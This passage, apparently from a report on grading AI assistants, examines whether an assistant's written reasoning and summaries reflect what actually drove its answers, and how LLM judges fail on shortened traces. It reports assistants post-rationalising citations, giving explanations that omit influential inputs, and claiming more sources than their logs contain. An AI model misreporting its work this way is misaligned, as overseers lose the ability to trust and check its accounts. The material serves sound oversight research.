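Reading an assistant's reasoning would be much easier than examining the model's internals. If the reasoning includes "I know the bridge opened in 1937, so I just need a page to cite", the citation is very probably post-rationalised. Reasoning that mentions neither the page nor memory is weaker evidence, because an assistant can use either without mentioning it.

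*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated reasoning with internal computation in five open models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in mathematics, logic and science, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They removed the features that were active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

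Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features, which had almost no effect. This suggests that written reasoning often engages concepts that also support the direct answer. But the effect varied greatly between layers of the model, and greater overlap in features was only weakly related to a larger effect. In the individual cases the researchers examined, important shared concepts did not always appear in the written reasoning.

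This evidence bears only indirectly on citations, because the questions came without retrieved pages and the study included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The experiment with planted hints by Luo and colleagues is more relevant. In it, the model's original explanations only weakly reflected which parts of the prompt had affected the answer. If explanations are similarly incomplete when a model uses retrieved pages, a grader can't assume that a page missing from the reasoning had no influence.

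A summary adds another step at which the mention of a source can disappear. The model may have written that it remembered the date, while the summary may include only that it confirmed the date online. Sometimes there is no summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an older forum thread, OpenAI acknowledged that its o3 model sometimes left out the summary, particularly when the request included tools. Those requests matter most for checking sources. OpenAI had already improved summaries for its GPT-5 models by then.

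An assistant's count of its sources is also questionable. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* found that the model often claimed more sources than the log contained. Where a log exists, a grader should use it for facts such as which pages the assistant opened, and treat the assistant's account as a claim to check.

### Grading from a shortened trace

Graders often receive a shortened trace, because long histories are expensive to process and agents may report only the results of their work. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how much this affects language-model judges. They took finished traces from four benchmarks, which covered the quality of an agent's steps, its safety and which of two traces was better. They then shortened the traces in three ways:

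- They combined several tool calls and their results into one larger action.
- They hid the work of a subordinate agent and showed only the result it returned.
- They replaced earlier history with a marker and kept the most recent events.

Seven models served as judges, and the researchers counted only verdicts that were correct when the judge saw the full trace. With the shortened trace, the judge gave a wrong verdict or none in 31.0% of cases where calls were combined, 30.9% where subordinate work was hidden, and 20.3% where history was missing. Restoring the missing records corrected 85.5% of these failures but caused new ones in 5.2% of the cases where the verdict had stayed correct.

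The judges failed in different ways depending on their instructions. These are the results for combined calls:

| How the judge reached its verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 15.8% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| First identified the visible evidence and decided whether it was enough | 10.6% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| Did the same, then audited its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% | 49.3% |

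The judge that answered directly had the lowest failure rate but the most wrong verdicts. The other two usually failed by giving no verdict, which may be the right response when a trace no longer contains the evidence. If a shortened trace omits the weather tool's result, for example, a careful judge can't confirm that the assistant reported the temperature correctly. Counting that abstention the same as a false accusation makes cautious judges look worse than they are. The comparison is also imperfect because each judge started from a different set of correct verdicts.

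Lost evidence doesn't explain all the failures. In a smaller experiment with two judges, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked the judges again after a failure without restoring any evidence, and 22.5% to 33.1% of the verdicts became correct. Some of the original verdicts were therefore probably unstable. Restoring only the names and order of the actions corrected 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring the full records corrected 73.6% to 82.5%. So a list of the tools an assistant called helps somewhat, but a judge mostly needs what the tools returned.

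The study removed records or replaced them with a marker, which differs from having a language model summarize them. A summary could keep the one value the judge needs, but it could also state that the assistant "verified the date" when the assistant had only seen the year in a headline. That would give the judge a reason to accept a false claim instead of abstaining. Sanayei and colleagues found that their grader became less accurate without the trace, so a company that grades from summaries should at least keep the original records for the judge to request.

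Even a complete trace can leave out consequences of an assistant's actions. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) found that a judge reading only the trace and a judge inspecting only the resulting files and accounts each caught harmful actions the other missed.
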